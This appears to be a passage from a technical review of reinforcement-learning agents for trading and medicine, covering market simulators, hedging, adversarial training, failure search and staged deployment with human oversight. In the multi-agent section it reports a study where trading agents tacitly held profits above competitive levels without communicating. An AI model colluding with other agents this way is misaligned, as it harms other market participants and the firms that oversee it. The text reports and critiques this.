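Real market history grows only as time passes, so developers who need more of it can simulate it. Simulation is common for agents that hedge, execute orders or make markets. Hedging means holding one asset to offset losses on another. An execution agent splits a large order into smaller ones and decides when to place them. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell an asset, and earns the difference between the two prices.

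A simulator can supply far more data than any exchange. One hedging agent trained on 360,000 simulated episodes of 60 trading days each, which is about 86,000 years of daily prices. Unlike recorded prices, a simulator can also respond to the agent's orders.

### How an order moves the price

Suppose an agent has to buy 2,000 shares. Sellers are offering 200 at $30.01, 300 at $30.02 and 500 at $30.03. A simple backtest lets the agent buy everything at the recorded price of $30.01, for $60,020. In a real market, the first 1,000 shares use up all three offers and cost $30,023. Other traders notice the demand and the next sellers ask for $30.04, so the remaining 1,000 shares cost $30,040. The total is $60,063, which is $43 more than in the backtest.

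This effect of an order on the price is called market impact. Here it adds only 0.07% to the cost, but that is more than the profit of a strategy that expects to earn 0.05% per trade. An agent trained on the fixed prices would also have no reason to split the order. In practice, buying quickly pushes the price up, while buying slowly leaves the trader exposed to other price changes.

Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, measure the result by the implementation shortfall, which is the total paid minus what the same shares would have cost at the starting price. In the example, the shortfall is $43. The extra $13 on the first 1,000 shares is the direct part of the impact, and the other $30 comes from other traders' reactions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), developers can work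 out the direct part from a recorded list of offers, but not the part caused by reactions.

### What a simulator has to assume

A simulator needs rules for how prices move, how much trading costs, whether an order is filled, and how other traders respond. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), a paper on execution agents, describes simulators ranging from short formulas for market impact to markets full of simulated traders.

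Espana and colleagues trained their execution agent in a queue-reactive model, in which the best offers to buy and sell form queues that grow and shrink at random, at rates that depend on their length. The agent did better than standard execution strategies in this simulator, but the simulator's settings came from trading in one French share, France Télécom, between 2010 and 2012.

Small changes to such settings can change what an agent learns. After a purchase has used up the best offers, the model's expected next price move is:

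expected move = [θ × (2 − ρ) − 1] × half a tick

A tick is the smallest price change. θ is the probability that the model's underlying price rises after the purchase. If it does, ρ is the probability that all the queues are redrawn around the new price. With the French values of 0.7 and 0.85, the expected move is −0.195 half-ticks, so the price tends to slip back and an agent gains by pausing. If θ were 0.9, the expected move would be slightly positive and pausing would cost money. The formula covers only the next moment. Over longer periods, the price fell back under nearly all the settings Espana and colleagues tried.

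*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) compared a simplified version of this model with two years of trading in four American shares. The simplified model reproduced the mix of orders and the average volatility well, but it produced too few extreme price moves and got the timing of orders wrong. In the real data, about a quarter of events came too soon after the previous one to be a reaction to it. Many probably came from fast traders racing to respond to the same signal. The model spread these events out, which made it overestimate how often a fast trader's order would succeed.

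The model also had no memory of past trades. In real markets, a large order moves the price quickly at first and then more slowly, and part of the move fades afterwards. Noble and colleagues added this price impact and tested a strategy with built-in price forecasts. As they let the strategy hold larger positions, its profit kept rising without the impact but levelled off or fell with it. A second, faster strategy also earned less once its own trades could move the price.

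These strategies were fixed, but an agent trained without the added impact would be rewarded for trading too much. The correction is an assumption, because Noble and colleagues matched the impact to a theoretical curve rather than to records of real large orders.

An agent can also overfit to the rules of an exchange. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, warns that an agent trained and tested on data from one exchange may depend on that exchange's fees and its rules about whose order goes first.

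A simulated market can match one feature of real markets without matching others. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) discusses a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders made random offers within a budget. The simulated market was about as efficient as one with experienced human traders, but models of this kind do not reproduce the extreme price moves of real markets. An agent trained in such a market would get little practice with the conditions that cause the largest losses.

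### A hedging agent tested on real option prices

A call option on a share index gives its owner the right to buy the index at a fixed price on a set date. Suppose a bank has sold a call option that rises in value by 50 cents when the index rises by $1. If the bank holds half a unit of the index, its gain on the index cancels its loss on the option. This ratio of 0.5 is the option's delta. It changes as the index moves, so the bank has to keep adjusting its holding.

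The option also gains value when volatility rises, a sensitivity called vega. Holding the index doesn't directly protect the bank against this, so delta-vega hedging uses another option as well as the index. If the sold option gains $0.21 for each point of volatility and a longer-dated one gains $0.30, the bank needs 0.21/0.30 = 0.7 units of the longer-dated option. If that option also has a delta of 0.5, those 0.7 units provide 0.35 of the required index exposure, so the bank needs only 0.15 units of the index.

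Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to do this job in a simulator and then tested it on real prices. The simulator used the Heston model, in which volatility changes at random but tends to return to a long-run level. The agent observed only what a trader could see: the prices of the index and both options, its two holdings, and the time left on each option. At each step it chose how much of the index and of the longer-dated option to hold, between 0 and 1 unit of each. It learned with PPO, using this reward:

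reward = profit − λ × profit²

The squared term penalises large gains as well as large losses, because a hedge is meant to keep the total value steady. λ sets the size of the penalty.

Without trading costs, the agent closely matched the mathematically optimal hedge in the Heston model. Colombi and colleagues then charged 0.01% on index trades and 1% on option trades, and scored each method by its average profit minus a penalty for variation. The model's hedge scored slightly better than the agent, with −0.23 against −0.26. When option trades cost 5%, the agent scored −0.51 and the model's hedge −0.87, because the agent traded less. However, the model's hedge does not account for costs, so it becomes easier to beat as costs rise.

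Colombi and colleagues fitted the simulator to option prices from each trading day of 2018 and trained a new agent. They tested it, without further training, on 1,193 episodes of real S&P 500 option prices from January 2019 to July 2022. They compared it with the delta and delta-vega hedges that traders calculate with the Black–Scholes formula. The table shows the standard deviation of profit as a percentage of the index's starting level, where lower means a steadier hedge.

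| Test data | Delta hedge | Delta-vega hedge | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Real, all years | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2019 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Overall, the agent was as steady on real prices as in the simulator, and its trading costs were about the same as the delta-vega hedge's. Its advantage came mainly from 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. In 2021 and 2022, it was less steady than the delta-vega hedge. It still had the best overall score in 2022 because the score includes average profit, and the agent made a small gain while both benchmarks lost money. But hedges are not meant to make a profit, and Colombi and colleagues say the average profits over the whole test can't be distinguished from zero.

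The agent also learned a bias from its simulator. In the Heston model, a jump in volatility fades over time, so it affects a short-dated option more than a long-dated one, and offsetting it takes more of the long-dated option. The agent held an average of 0.76 units of the long-dated option in simulation and 0.77 on real data, compared with 0.70 for the delta-vega hedge in both. Colombi and colleagues warn that such an agent is likely to share the shortcomings of the model it trained on.

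In 2020, the agent held 20% more of the long-dated option than the delta-vega hedge did. This gave it extra exposure to volatility, equal to about 18% of the sold option's vega. This exposure gains value when volatility jumps, so part of the agent's success that year may have been luck.

Colombi and colleagues consider their sample too small for strong statistical claims. The 1,193 episodes come from only 15 separate periods of 60 trading days, and all the episodes in a period follow the same index. The test also left out market impact and assumed that option trades always cost 1%, although the real cost averaged 1.94% in 2020.

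Simulation may not be the best source of training data when real data are available. Colombi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mikkilä and Kanniainen, in which an agent trained on real intraday S&P 500 prices hedged better than one trained in simulation. They also cite a 2026 study by Zernikov, in which agents trained only on real daily prices gave results that varied from year to year.

### Training against a hostile market

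If developers don't know which version of a simulator is right, they can train an agent in many versions. They can also add an adversary, a second program that looks for the versions in which the agent does worst. Spooner and Savani (2020) tried both approaches with a market maker in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

In the standard version of one simulated market, a market maker that adds a margin m to its selling price and subtracts it from its buying price makes about 140 × e^(−1.5m) trades on each side per episode. A wider margin earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades. Average profit is highest at a margin of about 0.67, where it reaches about 69 per episode across both sides.

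Spooner and Savani trained some agents in this fixed market and others in markets with randomly varied settings for the price trend, the number of orders, and how quickly trade falls off as the margin widens. A third group faced an adversary that could change all three settings at every step to reduce the market maker's profit. The table shows how the agents did in the standard market.

| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation |
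|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 |
| Random markets | 66.7 | 11.8 |
| Adversary | 65.1 | 6.7 |
| Fixed market, with a small penalty for holding stock | 66.1 | 7.4 |

Training against the adversary reduced average profit by about 3% in ordinary conditions and its variation by 44%. The adversary could turn the price against whatever stock the market maker was holding, so the agent learned to hold less. When the adversary controlled only the number of orders, or only how quickly trade fell off, the variation was no lower than with ordinary training. The last row shows that penalising the agent for holding stock achieved much of the benefit more simply.

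Training in random markets helped less than training against an adversary. When Spooner and Savani moved agents trained in the fixed market to random ones, the variance of the agents' profits rose by 98%, compared with 86% for agents trained in random markets. They report that the agents trained against an adversary also did best in these tests.

In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) repeated the comparison in more realistic simulated markets, where orders come in bursts and each trade moves the price. They judged agents by their average result in the worst 10% of cases. Across 19 test markets, the older adversarial method beat random training in only nine. Their method beat the older one in all 19 and random training in 18. However, it combined a stronger adversary with a network that keeps a memory of recent events, so the comparison doesn't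 show which of the two helped.

Yang and Xu's agents had probably not finished learning, so the new method may simply have learned faster. One of the 19 markets has the same settings as Spooner and Savani's standard market, where the best possible average is about 69. Yang and Xu's best agent earned 27 there, and the agent trained in that market earned only 15.

Research on hedging provides better evidence that adversarial training can reduce overfitting. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) trained networks on simulated price paths from the Heston model, then used an adversary to distort the paths slightly, keeping the average distortion within a fixed limit. A modest distortion raised the ordinary network's hedging loss from 1.93 to 2.45, and the largest raised it to about 8.

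He and colleagues found that including distorted paths in the training helped more when there was less data. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss on a million new, undistorted paths was 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training. With 100,000 paths, both methods had a loss of about 1.95, so training on distorted paths did little or no harm in ordinary conditions. The results were similar when they changed the simulator's settings by up to 10%. The ordinary networks had apparently fitted chance features of the small training sets, and the distortions made those features harder to exploit.

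There is little evidence from real prices. He et al. tested hedges for five large American companies from 9 March 2020, with one price path each. Adversarial training improved all five results when the simulator had used fixed settings. When the simulator had already used varied settings, adversarial training improved three results and made two slightly worse. The five tests are not independent because all the paths started during the same market crash.

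### When other traders learn too

An agent can also change the market it was trained for, especially if many firms use similar agents. Suppose a hedging agent sells 10,000 shares after the price falls. If 20 banks use agents trained in the same simulator, they may sell 200,000 shares at about the same time. The price then falls further, which can lead the agents to sell again. A simulator with only one hedging agent would not produce this spiral.

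*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, argues that a market can work well even if individual traders make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent. Agents trained on similar data, however, may all make the same mistake.

Agents that learn together may also stop competing. The review describes a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which trading agents, without any agreement or communication, kept their profits above the competitive level by reacting too weakly to information. In some markets, each agent held back because the others would punish it for competing harder. In others, the agents had learned the same bias, even where prices were efficient. Both behaviours made prices less informative and trading harder.

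Other simulations have produced more competition, and the agents' goals seem to affect how much. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), an agent rewarded for reducing its rival's profit took much of the trade and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which helps other traders. An agent that could switch between this goal and its own profit also won the largest market share but reduced its rivals' rewards less.

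These results make a good score against fixed opponents less reassuring. The agent may have learned to exploit the particular traders in its simulator, just as a maze agent can memorise its mazes. A stronger test would use opponents that the agent has not trained against and that continue to learn.

### From simulation to live trading

None of these studies tested agents with real money. The two hedging studies used past prices for their most realistic tests, and the execution and market-making agents traded only in simulators. He and colleagues write that industry has widely adopted deep hedging, the method they tested, but they report no results from live trading. Patrick Noble works at the trading firm Jump Trading, and one of Espana's co-authors works at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their papers report simulations, so they are not evidence of how either firm's own trading performs.

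A firm could measure an execution agent's value by randomly assigning similar orders to the agent or to the firm's usual method. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* recommends comparing the agent with a standard schedule for the same order, using the same information and a reference price fixed in advance. Comparing profit across the whole portfolio would also reward or penalise the agent for someone else's decision about what to buy.

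The review also recommends reporting rejected orders, delays, the share of orders completed and the worst results. An agent with a lower average shortfall may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce the firm's risk.

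## Testing for unfamiliar conditions and rare failures

An agent can do well on new patients or new prices and still fail in conditions that its test left out or that were too rare to appear in it. The maze researchers tested on separate levels, but the same generator produced both the training and test levels. To find out how an agent copes with unfamiliar conditions, testers have to decide which conditions to vary and keep some of them out of training.

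### Choosing what to vary and what to hold out

Kirk and colleagues describe this choice using a contextual Markov decision process, a collection of related decision problems, each with a context that stays the same throughout an episode. The context is the level's seed in a computer-generated game and the patient in medicine. It can affect where an episode starts, how the environment responds to actions, what the agent observes and how the reward is calculated. The agent may not be able to see the context. For example, nobody may know how quickly a patient's body clears a drug.

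Testers choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The survey gives patients as an example of contexts, and the trading column in this table applies the idea to markets.

| | Dosing agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient and the hospital | The market period and the exchange |
| Starting state | Blood pressure and organ function on arrival | Opening prices and holdings |
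| Response to actions | How strongly the drug raises blood pressure | How far an order moves the price |
| Observations | Which laboratory tests the hospital runs | How late the price data arrive |
| Reward | Usually the same for every patient | Depends on trading fees |
| Training contexts | Patients of 50–80 or 90–100 kg with healthy kidneys, and patients of 70 kg with weak kidneys | Volatility of 10–20% or 25–30% with low fees, and volatility of 15% with high fees |
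| Test inside the trained range | 85 kg, healthy kidneys | Volatility of 22%, low fees |
| Test of a new combination | 95 kg, weak kidneys | Volatility of 28%, high fees |
| Test outside the trained range | 130 kg | Volatility of 60% |

New combinations of familiar conditions need their own tests. An agent that has learned to treat heavy patients and patients with weak kidneys may still misjudge a heavy patient with weak kidneys. In markets, volatility and trading costs often rise together in a crisis, so a test that raises only one of them may be too easy.

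Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to cope with values entirely outside the range used in training. They expect a new category, such as an exchange with different rules, to be even harder to handle than a higher value on a familiar scale. Poor results in such conditions still help to show where people should stop relying on the agent. Ready-made test environments are of limited help in finding these limits. Of the 55 in their survey, 42 varied the starting state but only 19 varied how the environment responds to actions, which is one of the main ways patients differ.

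In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used a diabetes simulator to test eight algorithms that train an agent to earn reward while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. Each agent trained on one simulated patient and then treated nine others. On the training patients, seven of the algorithms kept glucose in the target range 83% to 89% of the time and met both of the study's safety targets. On new patients, time in range fell to between 74% and 78%, and none of the seven met either target.

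The eighth algorithm reached only 37% in training and 39% on new patients, so it had no generalisation gap but performed poorly in both. Training on a single patient is a severe handicap. Test episodes also lasted seven days, compared with one in training, so the change of patient may not explain the whole drop.

Testers rarely know how different real conditions will be, so it makes sense to test at several levels of difference. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated robots in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A two-legged walker trained with accurate sensors scored about 3,720 when tested with accurate sensors, 2,520 with moderate random sensor error and 940 with twice that error.

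Zhao and colleagues measured robustness by adding up the scores across levels, then compared seven variants of one algorithm. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust. The evidence is limited because there were only seven variants and some of the correlations were close to zero, but it is another reason not to choose an agent by its training score.

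### What a clean test record can hide

Average return is a poor guide to rare harm. Suppose one policy returns 10 in 999 of 1,000 episodes and −100 in the remaining one, in which a patient is seriously harmed. Its average return is 9.89, so it ranks above a policy that always returns 9.8 and never harms anyone. Testers therefore need to define serious harms in advance, such as dangerously low glucose or the loss of a fifth of an account, and count them separately.

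Even a count of zero does not prove that an agent is safe. If it fails in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 clean episodes, this is about 1%. At that rate, an agent would fail about 100 of every 10,000 patients.

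The test may also never include the condition that causes the failure. If a condition arises once in 1,000 episodes, the chance that none of 300 test episodes includes it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%.

| Clean test episodes | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

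These figures assume that the episodes are independent and resemble those in real use. The 1,193 option-hedging episodes that Colombi and colleagues tested came from only 15 separate periods. Fifteen independent periods without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 18%.

Testers who can create the rare condition need far fewer episodes. If an agent never fails in 300 episodes that all include the 1-in-1,000 condition, its failure rate in that condition is probably no more than 1%. The condition would then cause at most about one failure in 100,000 ordinary episodes. However, it is hard to know which conditions to create.

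### Searching for failures

In search-based testing, a program looks for conditions that make an agent fail. Testers describe each starting situation as a list of numbers, such as a patient's weight, blood pressure and sensitivity to a drug. The program runs the agent, keeps the situations that brought it closest to failure, then alters or recombines them and tries again. These searches test a finished agent, whereas an adversary in a simulated market does something similar during training.

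Running the agent is slow, so some methods train a second model to predict which situations will make the agent fail. One of them, INDAGO, learns from failures that occurred during the agent's training and can start its search from them. According to *FairTest* (2026), INDAGO found 50% more failures than the best earlier methods, and another method, PRT, halved the effort needed to find a failure compared with random testing.

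*DreamTest* (2026) warns that such counts can be misleading. The finished agent may be able to handle a situation it failed in early in training, and a search that starts from known failures may just find them again. The paper proposes rerunning the situations with the finished agent and counting only new failures.

Fuzzing, a related method from software testing, runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each had 12 hours on each of three simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, walking on two legs over rough ground and driving in a city. To avoid penalising agents for failing at something impossible, the researchers counted a failure only if another, highly reliable agent succeeded in the same situation. Tests in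 a medical simulator would need a similar check, because some patients die whatever the treatment.

The table shows the average number of distinct failures that each method found.

| Method | Hill climbing | Walking | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
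| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second in the two simpler tasks, mainly because no time is spent choosing the next test. It came fourth in city driving, where the fuzzers had 63 numbers to vary, although some methods' results there differed widely between repeats.

MDPFuzz found the most failures, but in city driving they fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. The starting situations that led to failures mostly differed between methods, so Kang and colleagues see benefits in combining the methods.

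The share of tests that fail during a search for failures can't be used as the agent's failure rate in use. In city driving, 15% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in failure, compared with 7% of random tests, because MDPFuzz is designed to search for failures. Estimating the failure rate in use requires a random sample of realistic episodes.

### Comparing an agent with a challenger

An agent can also perform poorly without failing outright. A dose may keep a patient alive but cause avoidable side effects. This is hard to detect because nobody knows the best possible return in most situations. Differential testing, also borrowed from software testing, avoids the problem by running two programs on the same input and comparing the results. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, adapted it to trained agents in a method called DELTA, which works as follows:

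1. A fuzzer tests the agent for two hours and records all its actions and their results.
2. An offline learning method uses these records to train a second agent, the challenger.
3. Both agents start from the same situation, and the program flags it if the challenger gets a higher return.
4. The program makes small changes to the most promising situations and repeats the comparison for two hours. It favours situations that are unfamiliar, that gave the challenger a large lead or in which the two agents behaved very differently.

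The challenger learns from the agent's failures as well as its successes, and can combine the best parts of different runs. It only has to outperform the agent in some situations, not overall. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Sun and Tang used for sepsis, produced the challengers that exposed the most problems.

Across five simulated control and robot-walking tasks, DELTA flagged an average of 2,518 starting situations per task, about 50% more than the best of three older search methods found with the same challenger. However, the count includes every situation where the challenger had a lead, however small, and many of the situations are similar. In the hill-climbing task, DELTA flagged 3,752 situations, but the agent's behaviour in them followed only three or four patterns.

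He and colleagues then retrained each agent on the runs where its challenger had done better. The table shows how this affected outright failures, such as falling over.

| Task | Failures found before retraining | Failures in the same situations after retraining | Failures found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Hill climbing | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
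| Hopping on one leg | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walking on two legs | 252 | 6 | 105 |

The original agents had succeeded in 93% to 99% of 100 ordinary episodes, but these rates were a poor guide to how many failures a search would find. The last column shows that a retrained agent needs a new search. After retraining, the walker still failed in only 6 of the 252 known situations, but the new search found 105 failures.

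Patients and markets are unpredictable, so the result of a single comparison between two agents may be due to chance. In such settings, He and colleagues run both agents five times from each situation and apply a statistical test at the 5% level. Even if the agents were equally good, the test would flag about one situation in 20.

None of the tasks was medical or financial. DELTA has to start both agents from the same situation, which is possible in a simulator or a replay of past prices but not with hospital records. It also scores the agents by their reward, so it can't detect a badly chosen reward.

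He and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that the challenger's failure to beat the agent confirms that the agent is close to the best possible. The challenger learned only from the agent's own behaviour, so it may have the same blind spots. They acknowledge elsewhere that the challenger may miss problems in situations that the first search explored too little.

### Checking the direction of a response

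Even without a simulator, testers can change one input describing a patient, keep the rest fixed and check that the agent's recommendation moves in the right direction. They don't need to know the exact dose the patient should get. Similarly, if a trading agent's inputs include the trading fee, raising the fee should not make it trade more.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested two sepsis models trained on the MIMIC-III records. MedDT imitates doctors and bases its doses on the patient's readings and earlier doses. HCT-RL is trained with conservative Q-learning and does not use earlier doses as an input. MedDT looked better on the standard measures. Its doses were closer to the doctors', and its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation was 65.3, compared with 63.4 for HCT-RL.

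Ren and Liao then set every patient's lactate to each of 15 levels, from very low to very high, without changing anything else. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, and patients with high levels normally need more support. As lactate rose, HCT-RL's doses increased steadily, by about 10% in total. MedDT's doses fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly recovered.

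Ren and Liao describe this as a reduction in vasopressors, but the test combined fluid and vasopressor doses into one figure, so it does not show which fell. Another test, using records from MIMIC-IV, measured vasopressors alone. It lowered the blood pressure in patients' records, either on its own or together with a rise in heart rate and lactate, a more dangerous combination. In the more dangerous case, MedDT recommended less vasopressor, while HCT-RL recommended more.

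They think MedDT learned this from dying patients, who often have high lactate and get less treatment once they move to comfort care. The records do not label that move. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the two models differ in several other ways.

Changing one input can also create a patient who could not exist, such as one with extremely high lactate and otherwise healthy readings, for whom a strange recommendation is less worrying. Ren and Liao designed both the tests and the model that passed them. They consider the tests a necessary screen, but not a way to show whether a policy helps patients.

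### Variation between training runs

Training the same agent twice can produce different policies. A random seed determines the network's initial weights and other chance events in training, and some seeds lead to much better results than others.

Ren and Liao trained each model with five seeds. To test sensitivity to measurement errors, they added random errors to patients' creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and recorded how much the recommended doses changed. MedDT was 2.8 times as sensitive as HCT-RL in the runs they featured, but 1.9 times as sensitive when averaged over all five seeds. The lactate and blood-pressure results come from only one run of each model, so it is unclear how much they would vary between runs.

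The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference matters. A 95% confidence interval for the average result is:

average ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation between them, and t comes from a standard table (2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten). The interval extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average with five runs, 0.72 with ten and 0.47 with 20. Developers need about 17 runs of each of two training methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between them, and about 64 runs of each to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Five runs are therefore enough to detect only very large differences.

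More test episodes do not make up for too few training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 policies for each setting and tested each policy in 20 episodes. This gives 240 returns per setting, but only 12 independent training runs.

Suppose ten runs have an average return of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the training method's average return is 43 to 57. The return of one more run is less certain, with a 95% prediction interval of 50 ± 2.26 × 10 × √(1 + 1/10), or 26 to 74. Reporting both intervals and the worst run is useful.

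If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will score about 65 on average. Anyone who repeats the training once should still expect a score of about 50. Reporting only the best run is misleading for the same reason as reporting only the best backtest. A hospital might receive the policy from the best run. That policy may really be better than the others, but its developers would need to test it again on cases they did not use to choose it.

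### Conditions that nobody thought of

The main objection to all these tests is that testers can vary only what they think of. Zhao and colleagues wrote that it is generally impossible to predict every condition an agent might meet in the real world. A search may find a combination that nobody expected, but only among the factors it can vary. If those factors don't include a faulty sensor or a suspended stock exchange, the search will not find the failures that such events cause.

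Training for one kind of disturbance sometimes helps with others. Zhao and colleagues found that robots trained with varied physical properties, such as weight and friction, often coped better with random errors in their sensors and movements too, though the benefit was not consistent. Testers could check for this benefit by leaving one type of disturbance out of development and using it only in the final test. External validation also helps, because another hospital's records will differ in ways that testers did not have to list in advance.

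Another approach is to check each decision while the agent is in use. Kwon and colleagues added a program called a shield to their diabetes agents. The shield predicts how a patient's glucose would respond to each of the agent's most likely actions, and makes the agent less likely to choose those it predicts would take glucose out of the safe range. It responds to predicted danger whatever the cause, so testers don't have to list the possible causes beforehand.

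For simulated type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield increased time in the target glucose range by about 14 percentage points with two of the algorithms. Across all the algorithms and types of diabetes, the effect ranged from that gain to a loss of 0.2 points. Among patients without pumps, glucose became more variable with three algorithms. The shield depends on accurate predictions, and its prediction model was trained in the same simulator. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unreported meal or sudden stress could make those predictions wrong.

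## Staged release, monitoring and official rules

Some failures appear only when an agent is used with real patients or in live markets. Developers can limit the harm by releasing the agent in stages, giving it a little more influence each time and deciding in advance which results would lead them to stop it.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a six-rung ladder. Higher rungs depend on lower ones, so a smooth launch does not make up for flawed records. Zhao sets no numerical pass marks. The last column gives examples of findings that should stop a policy.

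| Rung | Question | Finding that should stop the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | The reward favours discharging patients too early |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | The records omit severity, or doctors hardly ever gave the recommended dose |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | Estimators disagree, or giving no treatment scores just as well |
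| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The gain disappears under a slightly different reward |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when staff use it? | Patients do no better than a comparison group |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Harm rises after a change in patients, staffing or software |

At the lowest level, Zhao warns against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because an agent can break them when other rewards outweigh the penalty. Suppose giving a drug earns 2 points per patient but loses 100 points in the one patient in 200 who has an unrecorded allergy. The drug still gains 1.5 points on average, so the agent gives it. A fixed rule can instead block the drug until staff have checked for allergies.

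For identification, Zhao recommends dividing the data by hospital and by date, since a random split hides differences between places and periods. Zhao also wants each study to state the highest rung of the ladder it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for a clinical result. The ladder comes from a narrative review, and Zhao offers it as a way to organise evidence, not to certify safety.

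### Silent trials, advice and controlled rollout

In a silent trial, the agent runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its recommendations, so patients receive their usual care. The trial can show whether readings arrive in time, how often the software has to fill in missing values and how often the agent recommends an unusual dose. Such a trial could have revealed the AI Clinician's problem with missing measurements in the emergency department.

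A silent trial can't show whether the agent's doses help, because nobody receives them. If the agent recommends a high dose and the doctor gives a low one, the agent's next recommendation is based on the patient's condition after the low dose.

In the next stage, clinicians see the recommendations and can override them, so the patient's treatment depends on both the clinician and the agent. Suppose 5% of recommendations are harmful and clinicians catch 80% of those. Then 1% of all recommendations cause harm. If clinicians come to trust the agent and catch only 30%, the figure rises to 3.5%, although the agent has not changed. This over-reliance is called automation bias. Clinicians who receive too many alerts may also start ignoring good advice.

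Zhao recommends that studies specify when clinicians can override the agent and how researchers will analyse those overrides. A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Doctors in the randomised Shanghai insulin trial accepted nearly every dose, which could mean that the doses were good or that the doctors rarely questioned them.

A controlled rollout adds a comparison group. A hospital with 12 wards might introduce the agent in two wards a month, choosing the order at random. Researchers can then compare wards that have the agent with wards that don't have it yet, while allowing for changes over time that affect every ward.

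Experiments can run much faster when they test low-risk advice. In a micro-randomised trial, software decides at random, at each suitable moment, whether to send a message. One person with five such moments a day provides 210 randomised decisions in six weeks. Randomising a high-risk treatment that quickly would be unethical. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a line of research on encouraging physical activity through mobile phones, with helping to establish micro-randomised trials.

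### From paper trading to full positions

Paper trading is the financial counterpart of a silent trial. The agent receives live prices and chooses orders, but the software records the orders without sending them to the market. The prices did not exist when the agent trained, so it can't have memorised them. The results still depend on assumptions about which orders the market would have filled, and at what price.

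A firm can then let the agent trade real money within a small limit, such as 1% of the intended capital. Three months of trading reveal very little about skill, because the estimated annual Sharpe ratio still has a standard error of about 2. Trading costs can be measured much sooner. If the cost per trade has a standard deviation of 0.4%, 2,000 independent trades give the average to within about 0.02 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an agent that pays 0.10% per trade when its backtest assumed 0.05%.

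Costs measured on small orders may not hold for larger ones. A common rule of thumb is that an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size. An effect of 0.01% at one-hundredth of full size would then become 0.1% at full size, which would more than cancel the profit of a strategy that earns 0.05% per trade. The firm should therefore raise the limit in steps, perhaps to 5% and then 20%, and measure costs again each time. If costs exceed the forecast, it should return to the previous limit.

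### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the pilot has three stages of physician review. The system is not known to use reinforcement learning, but a developer could apply similar stages of review to an agent that does.

Patients upload photographs and answer health questions, and the system recommends a treatment from a short list of topical medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how oversight loosens.

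| Stage | Review by doctors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent doctors approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Doctors review prescriptions every week, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

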